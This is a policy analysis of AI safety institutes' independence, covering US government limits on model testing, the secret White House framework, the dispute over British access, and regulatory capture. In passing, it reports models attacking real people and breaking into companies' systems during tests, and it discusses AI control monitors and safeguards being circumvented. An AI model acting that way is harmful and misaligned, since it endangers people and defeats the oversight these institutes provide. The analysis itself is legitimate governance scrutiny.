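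Some invented numbers show what would help. Suppose that a developer's own red team finds 20 flaws and an institute finds 12. If 8 flaws are on both lists, the institute has added 4. The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many flaws exist. The developer found two-thirds of the institute's flaws (8 of 12), so if it found two-thirds of all flaws, the total is:

20 × 12 ÷ 8 = 30

The two teams have found 24 different flaws between them, which leaves about 6 undiscovered. If only 2 flaws were on both lists, the estimated total would be 120, and about 90 would be undiscovered. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

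The method assumes that the teams search independently. If both teams find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones, the overlap is large and the estimate is too low. Anthropic's decision to tell the institutes about known weaknesses would have the opposite effect, because their testers will look elsewhere. That is a sensible way to find more flaws in a limited time, but it makes the overlap a much less useful measure.

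Developers have good reason not to publish a flaw before fixing it. Afterwards, they could usually say when an institute reported it, how serious it was, whether they already knew about it, how long the repair took and whether the institute's retest succeeded. None of this would require explaining the attack. Computer security researchers have long had rules for reporting flaws privately and publishing them later. According to UK AISI's list of its work, the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre examined in September 2025 how far such rules could work for AI safeguards.

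Records of disagreements would be even more valuable. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee any action when an institute and a company reach different conclusions about safety. If a developer delayed a model it had wanted to release after an institute objected, the institute's influence would be obvious. When both sides report only the cases in which they agreed, readers can't tell whether the institute's advice changed the developer's decisions or matched what the developer already planned to do.

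## What happens when a government restricts the testing?

Governments, like developers, can limit an institute's work. In June 2026 the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. President Trump also gave the leading role in testing models' cyber abilities to the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect American military networks. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them.

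### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Much of it is about defending computer networks, for example by helping rural hospitals and community banks get security tools, including advanced AI models. Section 3 covers early testing of those models.

It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks, 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. They also had to choose the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". In the same 60 days, they had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under that framework, a developer can:

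- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive it
- help the government choose those partners, who would use their early access partly to protect critical infrastructure

Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still be following the order. The period ends when trusted partners receive the model, which could be weeks before the public does. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days.

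The NSA's director makes the key decision after consulting the president's science adviser, the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency, military officials and the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. In the order, "such a determination" could mean setting the threshold, deciding whether a particular model is above it, or both. The Federation of American Scientists thinks it means both.

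NIST has a much smaller role. The agencies must consult its director when they design the tests and the framework, but the NSA's director does not have to consult NIST before designating a model. The order does not mention CAISI.

Section 3 ends with a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July briefing for Congress by the Congressional Research Service, warned that the voluntary process could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short.

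### How voluntary is it?

The clause limits only section 3, and the government has other powers. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June the government used export controls to effectively take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market. The Commerce Department was concerned that users could bypass the models' safeguards. IT Pro reported that Anthropic resolved the dispute by tightening those safeguards and offering the government more early access.

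Later that month the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 on 9 July.

The government may also have gained a veto over who gets early access. CNBC's sources said Anthropic and OpenAI now needed official approval for their lists of early users, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary.

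A developer can therefore refuse to join the framework without breaking the order, but it knows what happened to Anthropic's models in June. In August, senators used the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) to ask the administration how it decides that a model is dangerous enough to restrict. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

### The unpublished framework

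The White House said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order made the cyber tests classified but not the framework, so many people expected to read it. But a White House official told Axios that just because something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

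On 4 August, officials went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. Little has become public, as the table shows.

| Part of the process | What the public knows |
|---|---|
| Cyber tests | They exist, but their contents are classified |
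| Threshold for a covered frontier model | Classified, and shared with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Length of government access | Up to 30 days |
| Terms of that access | The subjects they must cover, such as confidentiality and intellectual property |
| Types of model | Closed models only, according to press reports |
| Participating companies | Some of those that attended the August meeting |
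| Trusted partners | No criteria for choosing them |

In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led more than 25 organisations from the left and right in asking Trump to publish the framework. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the group argued secrecy helps the biggest companies. A start-up that hasn't seen the rules can't plan for a review or tell investors how long it might delay a product. Accounts differ on how many small companies the White House consulted. Fortune's sources said that several attended the August meeting, while Semafor reported that officials had generally left them out.

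The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued four government bodies under the Freedom of Information Act. It wanted the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the process, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* reports that the group also asked for the contractual arrangements.

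The government responded within two weeks with 132 pages of records but had blacked out almost everything. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who received a copy, learned little from them except that the president's science adviser and the government's chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

In early November, the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents despite the government's September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

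### CAISI stops publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order. One of them was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI could still test models and work with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

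Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026) asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's role and wanted the two agencies to work together.

Budd's best example was CAISI's published work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to the full letter in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), this work helped American businesses avoid unsafe software. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so CAISI had no need to protect an American company's unreleased product, and attackers could already study the models. A pause that covers such reports deprives defenders of information without hiding much from attackers.

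Some of CAISI's findings still appeared in the joint assessment of Kimi K3, but the centre had not resumed publishing its own reports by 8 November, when ABC News carried an Associated Press investigation. Two former officials told the AP that the government had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that the White House would alter or suppress their findings, while others thought the arrangement could bring the centre more influence and money.

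On 24 November, NIST released a draft guide to measuring uplift, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The American institute can evidently still publish advice on testing models, but the guide does not review any model. There is no public sign that those reviews have resumed, though the White House says it finished the framework in August.

### The dispute over British access

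The June export controls had already stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 only for a group of American organisations. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that the company said it was working with the US government to offer the model to more partners, including some abroad.

UK AISI did not get to test the model before its launch, the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. The Financial Times reported that British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. Yet UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release that same week.

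On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior American official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before developers shared new models with partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The official said this was the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg on 25 September.

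On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position. The Straits Times carried a Reuters story on the report, which described the change as a softer American approach to international AI safety. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately commented. UK AISI then tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before the model's release in November, so it had regained access to Anthropic's models.

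It isn't certain that the White House was responsible for the decision on Mythos 5.1. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with the request, but the company has not publicly explained itself. If the policy applied to every new model, American officials may have finished testing Astra early enough for UK AISI to test it next. Or they may have applied the policy less consistently than the official claimed.

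### Should American testers go first?

The argument for letting American testers go first is strongest when a model can find previously unknown software flaws, because whoever has the model first can repair their own systems before an attacker gets similar help. Under the order, the Treasury leads a clearinghouse in which government and industry look for flaws and coordinate repairs. Limiting early access also reduces the risk of theft.

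In September, the White House could also have cited concerns about UK AISI's security. Mythos 5 had attacked real people during the institute's July test, and the institute did not report making its promised security changes until 1 October. A government might reasonably have wanted to withhold the model's successor from the institute until then, and the Telegraph reported the reversal only ten days later. But the official didn't mention the incident, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic had also broken into other companies' systems during tests.

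Testing in turn costs time, though. In the ten-day test in the earlier example, setup and reporting took six days, and the testers made 75 attempts a day in the remaining four. Suppose instead that a developer allows 40 days before release. If American testers use the first 30, UK AISI has ten days and can make 300 attempts. If both start on the first day, UK AISI can make:

(40 − 6) × 75 = 2,550 attempts

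If every attempt fails, 300 attempts can rule out a success rate above about 1%, and 2,550 can rule out one above about 0.12%. The developer could postpone the release to give UK AISI more time, but it is not obliged to.

The American and British institutes tested models together in 2024, and they could do so again. The United States would lose part of its head start on repairs, but probably only a small part. American and British hospitals use much of the same software, and UK AISI could help find flaws in it. The US government would also get a second opinion from an ally whose institute has about eight times CAISI's budget.

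The September request also affected people outside Britain. Since CAISI stopped publishing, UK AISI has been the most important government source of public findings about American models. If it loses access, the public has to rely more on what the companies report about themselves.

### Who can check the NSA?

A government has good reasons to keep a cyber test secret. Publishing the NSA's questions would spoil the test and tell foreign hackers which kinds of attack the agency was worried about. If the NSA published the threshold, a developer could aim to score just below it. Secrecy also lets the NSA base its tests on real intrusions that it could not describe in public.

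These reasons are much less persuasive for the framework, which sets out how companies take part and how the government must handle their models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision to withhold it "baffling". The White House could publish those terms and keep the questions and threshold classified.

Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax limits on military uses of its models. The June export controls also affected Anthropic. The Commerce Department may have been right about the models' safeguards, but outsiders can't check whether the department held OpenAI to the same standard.

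A different objection, from the Federation of American Scientists, is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the NSA's mock networks were harder to cross than real ones, the agency might clear a model that could get through a hospital's defences. Nobody outside the small group that runs the test could notice the mistake.

The NSA also wants to use the models. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The New York Times had reported that the NSA was trying out a version of Mythos to test American military defences and to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. An agency that gets early access to covered models has a reason to set the threshold low, while a White House that wants fast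 releases has a reason to prefer a high one. Because the threshold is secret, outsiders can't tell which interest prevailed.

The civilian cybersecurity agency shares responsibility for the tests and could act as a check on the NSA. But the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that the administration has cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

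Other experts could review a secret test if they had security clearances. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using government-funded research centres that already do classified work. Suppose that the NSA misses one in five dangerous models, and that a research centre with its own tests would also miss one in five. If their mistakes are independent, the share that both miss is:

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or one in 25

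If the centre only reruns the NSA's tests, it will probably miss most of the models the NSA missed, and the share will stay close to one in five. The reviewers therefore need permission both to see the NSA's tests and to design their own.

Even cleared reviewers could not give the public much evidence. Taylor wants public benchmarks to provide that evidence, with results people can interpret. The NSA could keep its hardest tests secret while CAISI published simpler ones.

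### What a cyber threshold misses

A model qualifies as a covered frontier model based on its cyber abilities alone. One that could help a novice grow a dangerous virus, or that deceived its developer, would not count unless it was also good at hacking. Leaks to the press suggest that the framework leaves out many of the main concerns about AI safety, according to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*.

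The most capable general models are often dangerous in several ways. Mythos 5, for example, had strong hacking abilities, and Anthropic also found it hard to decide whether the model had passed its threshold for novel biological weapons. A cyber threshold might therefore cover a model like this even if its biological abilities were the greater danger. But thirty days of cyber testing would reveal little about those biological abilities, and a specialised model that designs proteins might have no cyber abilities and so not reach the threshold.

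CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers also allow it to test for biological and chemical threats, and the order did not cancel those agreements. The order's narrow threshold therefore limits public knowledge more than testing, because CAISI may find a biological danger but cannot currently publish a report on it.

The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported that it would apply only to closed models, and Defense One later said the same, though the order makes no such exception. Chinese developers would be unlikely to give the NSA their models before release anyway, but American companies also develop open models, including Nvidia, which took part in the August meeting.

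The exception makes little sense from a security point of view. Since a developer can't withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it, a test before release is the last chance to stop a dangerous one.

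## How independent are the institutes of the developers?

UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, described itself as "an independent evaluator" three months after it opened (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It later argued in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that outside evaluators often have legitimacy because they have no conflicts of interest, "including in choosing which risks to evaluate for".

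An institute can be independent of developers in some ways but not others. British taxpayers fund UK AISI, but any developer can refuse it access to an unreleased model. The table therefore splits independence into seven questions. The last column covers non-profits and companies that test models, such as METR and Irregular. "Unknown" means that the organisation has not answered the question publicly.

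| Question | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office | Private evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the threats? | The institute, within limits set by ministers | The institute, within limits set by the Commerce Department and White House | The Office, within the AI Act | The evaluator, its client or both |
| Who chooses the models? | The institute, but developers must agree to tests before release | The institute, but developers must agree to tests before release | The Office | The evaluator or client, but developers must agree to tests before release |
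| Can a developer refuse access? | Yes | Yes | Not without risking a penalty | Yes |
| Does the developer see a report before publication? | It hears findings, but any right to edit is unknown | It hears some findings, but any right to edit is unknown | Unknown | Depends on the contract |
| Who pays? | British taxpayers | American taxpayers | The EU budget | Donors, governments or developers |
| Do staff move between it and developers? | From developers, yes. To developers, unknown | Yes, in both directions | Unknown | Unknown |
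| Can a finding stop a release? | No | No, though other parts of the government have restricted models | The Office can require a developer to withdraw a model | No |

The two institutes are most independent in their funding. AISI reports its funding as £66 million a year, and developers have no say in that amount. The institutes are weakest on access and on the power to stop a release. The most important unknown is what a developer may do to a report before it is published.

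### Who reads the report first?

UK AISI aims to give developers its results before they release a model, so that they have time to fix problems. A developer that only sees the results has little power over what the institute reports. It has more if it can check a draft for mistakes and trade secrets, and it has a veto if it must approve the text. Outsiders don't know which of these arrangements the institutes have agreed to.

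UK AISI said in 2024 that it would publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national security information. Looking back on its first year, it again said it could not release everything. It has not explained who decides what counts as proprietary.

Suppose UK AISI finds that a model can cross the mock hospital network, but only with a tool that the developer has not yet announced. The developer asks the institute to leave the tool out of its report so that rivals don't learn about it. The request is reasonable, but the report would then understate what customers will soon be able to do, and readers wouldn't know that the developer had asked for a change.

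A board that included an industry representative had to approve the Active Site laboratory trial for publication, but no comparable arrangement is known at UK AISI or CAISI.

UK AISI's record suggests that developers have no general veto over what it publishes. It published its report on Mythos 5's attacks on real people, and later its doubts about Opus 5.5's good score, which Anthropic disagreed with. Anthropic either could not block these statements or chose not to.

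Secrecy can also protect an institute from developers. UK AISI keeps its detailed methods confidential so that nobody can train a model to pass its tests, and it wants developers to guarantee that they won't log those tests. Inside the institute, each major company and each pre-deployment exercise has a code name, and only staff named on a list can see the details.

### What could a blunt report cost?

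Voluntary access gives even an honest institute a reason to be polite. Suppose that a developer releases five models a year, and that the institute helps it fix three serious flaws in each. The institute is about to publish a blunt report, and its director thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the developer will respond by withholding its models for a year. The expected cost of the report is:

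0.2 × 5 × 3 = 3 serious flaws that nobody fixes before release

A director who cares only about public safety might soften the report to avoid that outcome. The developer doesn't have to threaten anyone, so there would be no letter or meeting for a journalist to discover.

Developers have used their freedom to refuse access. In May 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* cited press reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give UK AISI the early access it had asked for. A study from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, also found no common framework for granting or revoking outside evaluators' access, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*.

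It is much harder to show that a developer has refused an institute access in order to punish it. The most suspicious case is Anthropic's decision to launch Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI first. The institute had published its report on Mythos 5's attacks four weeks earlier.

But a better explanation is that the White House wanted American officials to test new models first. The August report described misbehavior by OpenAI's model too, yet OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

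There is also no sign that UK AISI became more cautious. It published its critical finding about Astra on 28 September, while its access to both companies' new models was in doubt. If it had been trying to please OpenAI, it could easily have waited two weeks.

### How much do testers rely on the developer's account?

Even with access, testers need help from the people who built the model. UK AISI says good testing requires regular technical discussions with the developer's staff about what the model can do, how to bring out its abilities and which safeguards the company plans to use. It also asks for the developer's test results so it can calibrate its own tests against them.

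The developer's test results are most useful when they show more dangerous capability than the institute's. If UK AISI's agents cross the mock network in 10% of attempts and the developer's do so in 40%, the institute knows that its elicitation is weak. If the developer also reports 10%, the institute may stop looking for better methods even if both teams have missed the same one. A developer could cause this error without lying, by not trying very hard in its own tests.

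The institute also has to trust the developer about which model it is testing. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned in 2024 of a "bait-and-switch", in which a safety institute tests one version and the public gets another. It also said that testers usually reached models through a programming interface and could not examine the training data. UK AISI has since had reduced-safeguard versions of some models, but it has also considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and resemble the final one. The developer knows far more than the institute about how closely a proxy resembles the final model.

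A developer's timetable can also limit the depth of a test. UK AISI has described three tiers of testing, in which a worrying result at one tier leads to the next. The lightest tier takes one to two weeks, including checks and a report. Tests in the second tier take another one to two weeks, and those in the deepest can take several weeks. If a developer allows only two weeks, the institute may therefore have time for only the lightest tier, even if the results call for further testing.

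Before it gets a model, UK AISI plans the tests, drafts the report and sets out the kinds of headline claim it expects to make. This makes it harder for a developer to influence the report once testing is under way, because staff who want to play down a bad result must depart from a plan that their research directors have already reviewed. If the institute also published these plans, outsiders could check whether it had followed them.

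### Judging safeguards it helped to build

UK AISI risks a conflict of interest when it helps a developer strengthen its safeguards and then gives an opinion on them, as an accountant would by auditing books they had prepared. AISI describes "close collaborations" that give it privileged access to companies' development approaches and let it support their safety decisions.

In 2025, UK AISI judged that OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger. It was partly judging its own work, but the judgment still looks fair because the institute also admitted that it could get past the safeguards. An evaluator that had not worked with OpenAI might have been harsher, but would not have known which protections to switch off to find the flaws.

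This is the main argument for closeness, and the government also made it when it praised the institute's "close working relationships" with developers. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* disagrees and calls for safety evaluation that is "insulated from industry partnerships". An institute could satisfy both views by having one team help the developer and another, which took no part in the repairs, judge the result. UK AISI already restricts information within the institute, so it has some basis for this separation.

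Joint work can also change what the developers do. Geoffrey Irving, who was UK AISI's chief scientist, recalls in *Reflections on AISI* that when the institute began research on AI control (ways to contain a model that might work against its users), no developer had such protections, so the institute had to invent defences and then attack them in simulations. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitors of this kind. Irving doesn't claim that the institute's research was the reason, but the developers moved towards what the institute was already studying, whereas critics of joint research fear that institutes will follow the developers.

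### People who change sides

*Both eyes open* (2023), a paper about how to regulate AI, explains why close ties between officials and industry are so common. The people qualified to oversee an industry are often the people qualified to work in it, and companies may find ways to reward helpful officials. Several senior people have moved between the institutes and the developers:

| Person | Before | At the institute | Afterwards |
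|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind | Research director, then chief scientist of UK AISI | Announced plans for an AI safety non-profit in 2026 |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | Chief technology officer of UK AISI | No later move known |
| Elizabeth Kelly | The White House | First director of the American institute | Anthropic |
| Collin Burns | OpenAI, then Anthropic | Chosen to direct CAISI in April 2026 | Removed within days |

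Irving offers unusual first-hand evidence of the beliefs people bring with them from a company. When he left Google DeepMind, he believed that most of the safety research he cared about was best done inside a developer. He now thinks he was wrong and blames his "AI lab blinders". He says groupthink and other factors keep company safety teams to a narrow range of strategies. His earlier belief could affect his advice without any lobbying from Google DeepMind, though his change of mind suggests that time at an institute can weaken such beliefs.

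In Irving's first days at the institute, officials asked him to help word the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises that AI companies, including Google, made in May 2024. He was therefore advising on promises that his former employer would sign, and he was one of the few people in government who could tell whether the technical details made sense. Nothing in his account suggests that he favoured the company, but a new recruit can be in a position to do so within days of joining.

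Kelly moved the other way. She oversaw the American institute's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and left in February 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2025). She now runs Anthropic's Beneficial Deployments team, according to a profile by the conference organiser Concordia (*Elizabeth Kelly*). There is no public evidence that she gave Anthropic better terms, and OpenAI signed an agreement at the same time. But the terms are not public, so outsiders can't check. An official who might one day want to work for a developer also has a reason to avoid antagonising it, even if nobody has offered them a job.

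Financial interests are easier to deal with. When the technology investor Ian Hogarth became chair of UK AISI's predecessor in June 2023, he had investments in four companies directly within its scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. Under terms set out in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, he sold his shares in the first three at their June 2023 value and arranged to make no personal gain from the fourth. If a stake had risen from £100,000 in June 2023 to £1 million when he sold it, he would have received £100,000.

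Hogarth also sold his stake in Faculty, an AI company that officials considered out of scope. This was wise, because Faculty worked with the institute on some of its first safeguard tests. He kept his position at the investment firm Plural but agreed to stay out of its decisions about companies within the institute's scope, and not to share inside information with outside interests. These terms deal well with the chair's financial conflicts of interest, but they don't cover the rest of the staff. A register of interests also can't record the assumptions that people bring from a previous job.

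### CAISI's directors

Burns's time at CAISI was cut short more by politics than by conflicts of interest. He started on a Monday in April 2026 and the White House forced him out that Thursday, according to Slashdot's (2026) summary of the Washington Post's reporting. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*, citing the same newspaper, says that officials acted after they realised he had worked for Anthropic. The company was in a legal fight with the administration over military uses of its models. In Mitchell's (2026) *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, a Commerce Department official gave a milder account, saying that the department had decided to move in a different direction while Burns was still joining.

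If the White House had been worried about industry influence in general, it could have required Burns to sell any shares and stay out of decisions about his former employers, which would have covered OpenAI as well. Removing him reduced one company's possible influence over CAISI, but it also showed his successors that they needed the White House's approval.

Chris Fall replaced him. Fall had been an Energy Department official and then a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, so his background raised fewer questions about his independence from the developers. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former engineering dean at Purdue University, took over as acting director. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent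 director within weeks, but in September ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026) still mentioned only Raman's acting appointment.

Three people had led CAISI, or been about to, within four months. This turnover could weaken CAISI's position with developers, although it is not evidence of their influence. A director who expects to leave within months has little time to learn what an agreement provides, let alone renegotiate it.

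### Which harms do the threat models leave out?

Industry might influence testing most effectively by preventing certain tests from being run. UK AISI set its first priorities after discussions with industry and academia. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute reported that many evaluators thought testing practices suited companies better than the public or regulators. It argued that commercial incentives lead developers to test for performance and for harms that would damage their reputation.

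Weapons and cyberattacks are fairly comfortable subjects for a developer because a terrorist or criminal causes the harm and the company's safeguards help prevent it. Bias is more awkward because the product itself causes the harm in ordinary use.

UK AISI studied bias at first. In one experiment, a model gave careers advice to an invented teenager who liked French and history. When the researchers told it that the teenager's parents were affluent, it recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it did so 13% of the time and usually suggested becoming a historian instead. A year after UK AISI published this work, the government said the institute would no longer focus on bias.

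There is no public evidence that developers asked for the decision, which Kyle announced as the responsible minister, though they may have welcomed it. UK AISI's criteria also favour work on risks other than bias. It looks for risks with the greatest potential for harm, subjects in which government has special expertise, and gaps that others aren't filling. Even without any influence from companies, a nerve agent meets the first two criteria much more clearly than unfair careers advice does.

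Loss of control is a better test of whether developers keep awkward subjects off the institutes' list of threats, because it involves the developers' own products acting against people. UK AISI has made it a large part of its work, but CAISI's 2025 directions leave out loss of control of American models. That omission suits American developers, though it also fits the administration's view that foreign AI was the main danger.

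Developers can unintentionally affect which tests the institute runs. Irving explains that where developers agree on the details of a threat model and have defences in place, as with biological misuse, the institute can concentrate on breaking those defences. Developers disagree widely about loss of control, so the institute has had fewer real defences to attack.

Research on AI and work is another area where independence is a concern. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) argues for giving workers and unions more influence over AI policy. UK AISI studies AI's economic effects partly under a research agreement with Google DeepMind, which sells products that could replace workers. The company has data the institute couldn't get elsewhere, but it would still be better if someone without a stake in the results helped choose the questions.

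The research that institutes draw on may have similar gaps. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) argues that technology companies shape research by restricting access to data and taking advantage of lenient rules on disclosing funding. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that five of the 17 people who wrote a proposal for evidence-based AI policy had commercial ties that the proposal did not disclose. Undisclosed ties are a good reason to examine an argument more closely, but they don't make it wrong. Neither paper shows that an institute changed its priorities because of industry influence.

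### Is this regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains undue influence over the officials who regulate it. The idea owes much to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that companies often want regulation because a regulator can serve them instead of the public, by fixing prices or keeping out competitors. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* applies the term to the influence that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have over AI policy.

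UK AISI and CAISI have little of the power that Stigler had in mind. They issue no licences, set no prices and can't keep a start-up out of the market. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes this as an advantage because, if other agencies do the regulating, the institutes can work closely with companies and advise the regulators on what they learn.

This arrangement makes the institutes less tempting to capture, but any bias in their tests will affect regulators who rely on them. Even without legal power, the institutes can also benefit developers by giving the impression that the government has checked a model. A customer who reads in a system card that a government institute tested the model may well assume that it passed. UK AISI says that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model's safety. The AI Now Institute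 worried that superficial checks in the name of security could still give systems "a clean chit before they are ready".

Stigler's worry fits the institutes' work on standards better. If the good practice that UK AISI and developers agree on later becomes a formal standard, large companies could support expensive requirements that they already meet and smaller rivals can't afford. Nobody has shown that this has happened, and expensive requirements may be justified when a model is dangerous. But it would be worth checking who suggested each requirement.

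CAISI's case is different because the Commerce Department openly instructed it to guard against burdensome regulation abroad, though the companies may like that instruction. According to Axios, the department's directives also shaped the renegotiated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Calling this capture by the companies would obscure the department's responsibility.

The public evidence so far shows that developers can refuse access and have done so, that industry helped UK AISI set its first priorities, and that staff have moved both ways between developers and the institutes. It contains no case in which a developer made either institute change, delay or drop a finding. Critical results such as the August 2026 incident report are evidence against the theory that UK AISI is captured, but they would be stronger evidence if it published everything, because an institute that wanted to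 protect developers might still publish some bad news, especially about an incident that outsiders had already noticed.

The Ada Lovelace Institute later made a different criticism, in July 2026, when it credited UK AISI with world-class technical capacity but said that UK AISI still relied on voluntary cooperation and had no connection to regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Even a completely honest institute in this position could see only the models that developers chose to show it, and could only advise if it found one too dangerous to release.

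## Would legal powers or outside auditors remove the limits?

The European Union can already make a developer give it access to a model, and three bills in Congress would let American officials stop a dangerous model. The White House prefers outside auditors, private experts whom a developer hires to inspect its safety work. Its Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, has given developers until 31 December 2026 to hire auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

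| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who checks the developer | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | In force, though the code is voluntary | The AI Office, experts it appoints and evaluators hired by developers | The AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Mainly the developer | Nobody, under this law |
| White House accord | Voluntary | An auditor hired by the developer | The developer |
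| FRONTIER Act | Bill, revised in November | Private auditors, some with a government licence | The commerce secretary, for limited periods |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Private verification organisations | The government, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | The commerce secretary |

The AI Act's rules for general AI models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. The code of practice gives developers of the most capable models a recognised way to comply. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists the code among the agreements American companies have signed.

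SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* that the idea is for companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and for government bodies to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar legal frameworks.

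Britain has no such law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has asked for one, but Burnham's government wants countries to agree on principles first.

### Access

The AI Office has the strongest right of access now in force, while UK AISI has to negotiate for anything similar. The Office can evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's documents don't show whether the developer has complied or if the Office needs to investigate a serious risk. It can ask for access to source code as well as to the model.

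However, the Office's powers mainly cover models that developers offer in Europe. They would also be of little use if the US government forbade a company to comply, and its June export controls on Anthropic's models suggest that it could do so.

U.S. bills differ most over who would do the testing. The July text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make the largest developers hire a licensed verifier and give it whatever records, staff and systems it reasonably needed. The verifier would have to describe in its report any material limit on its access. Even this modest rule would improve on Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, which doesn't say how much time outside testers had.

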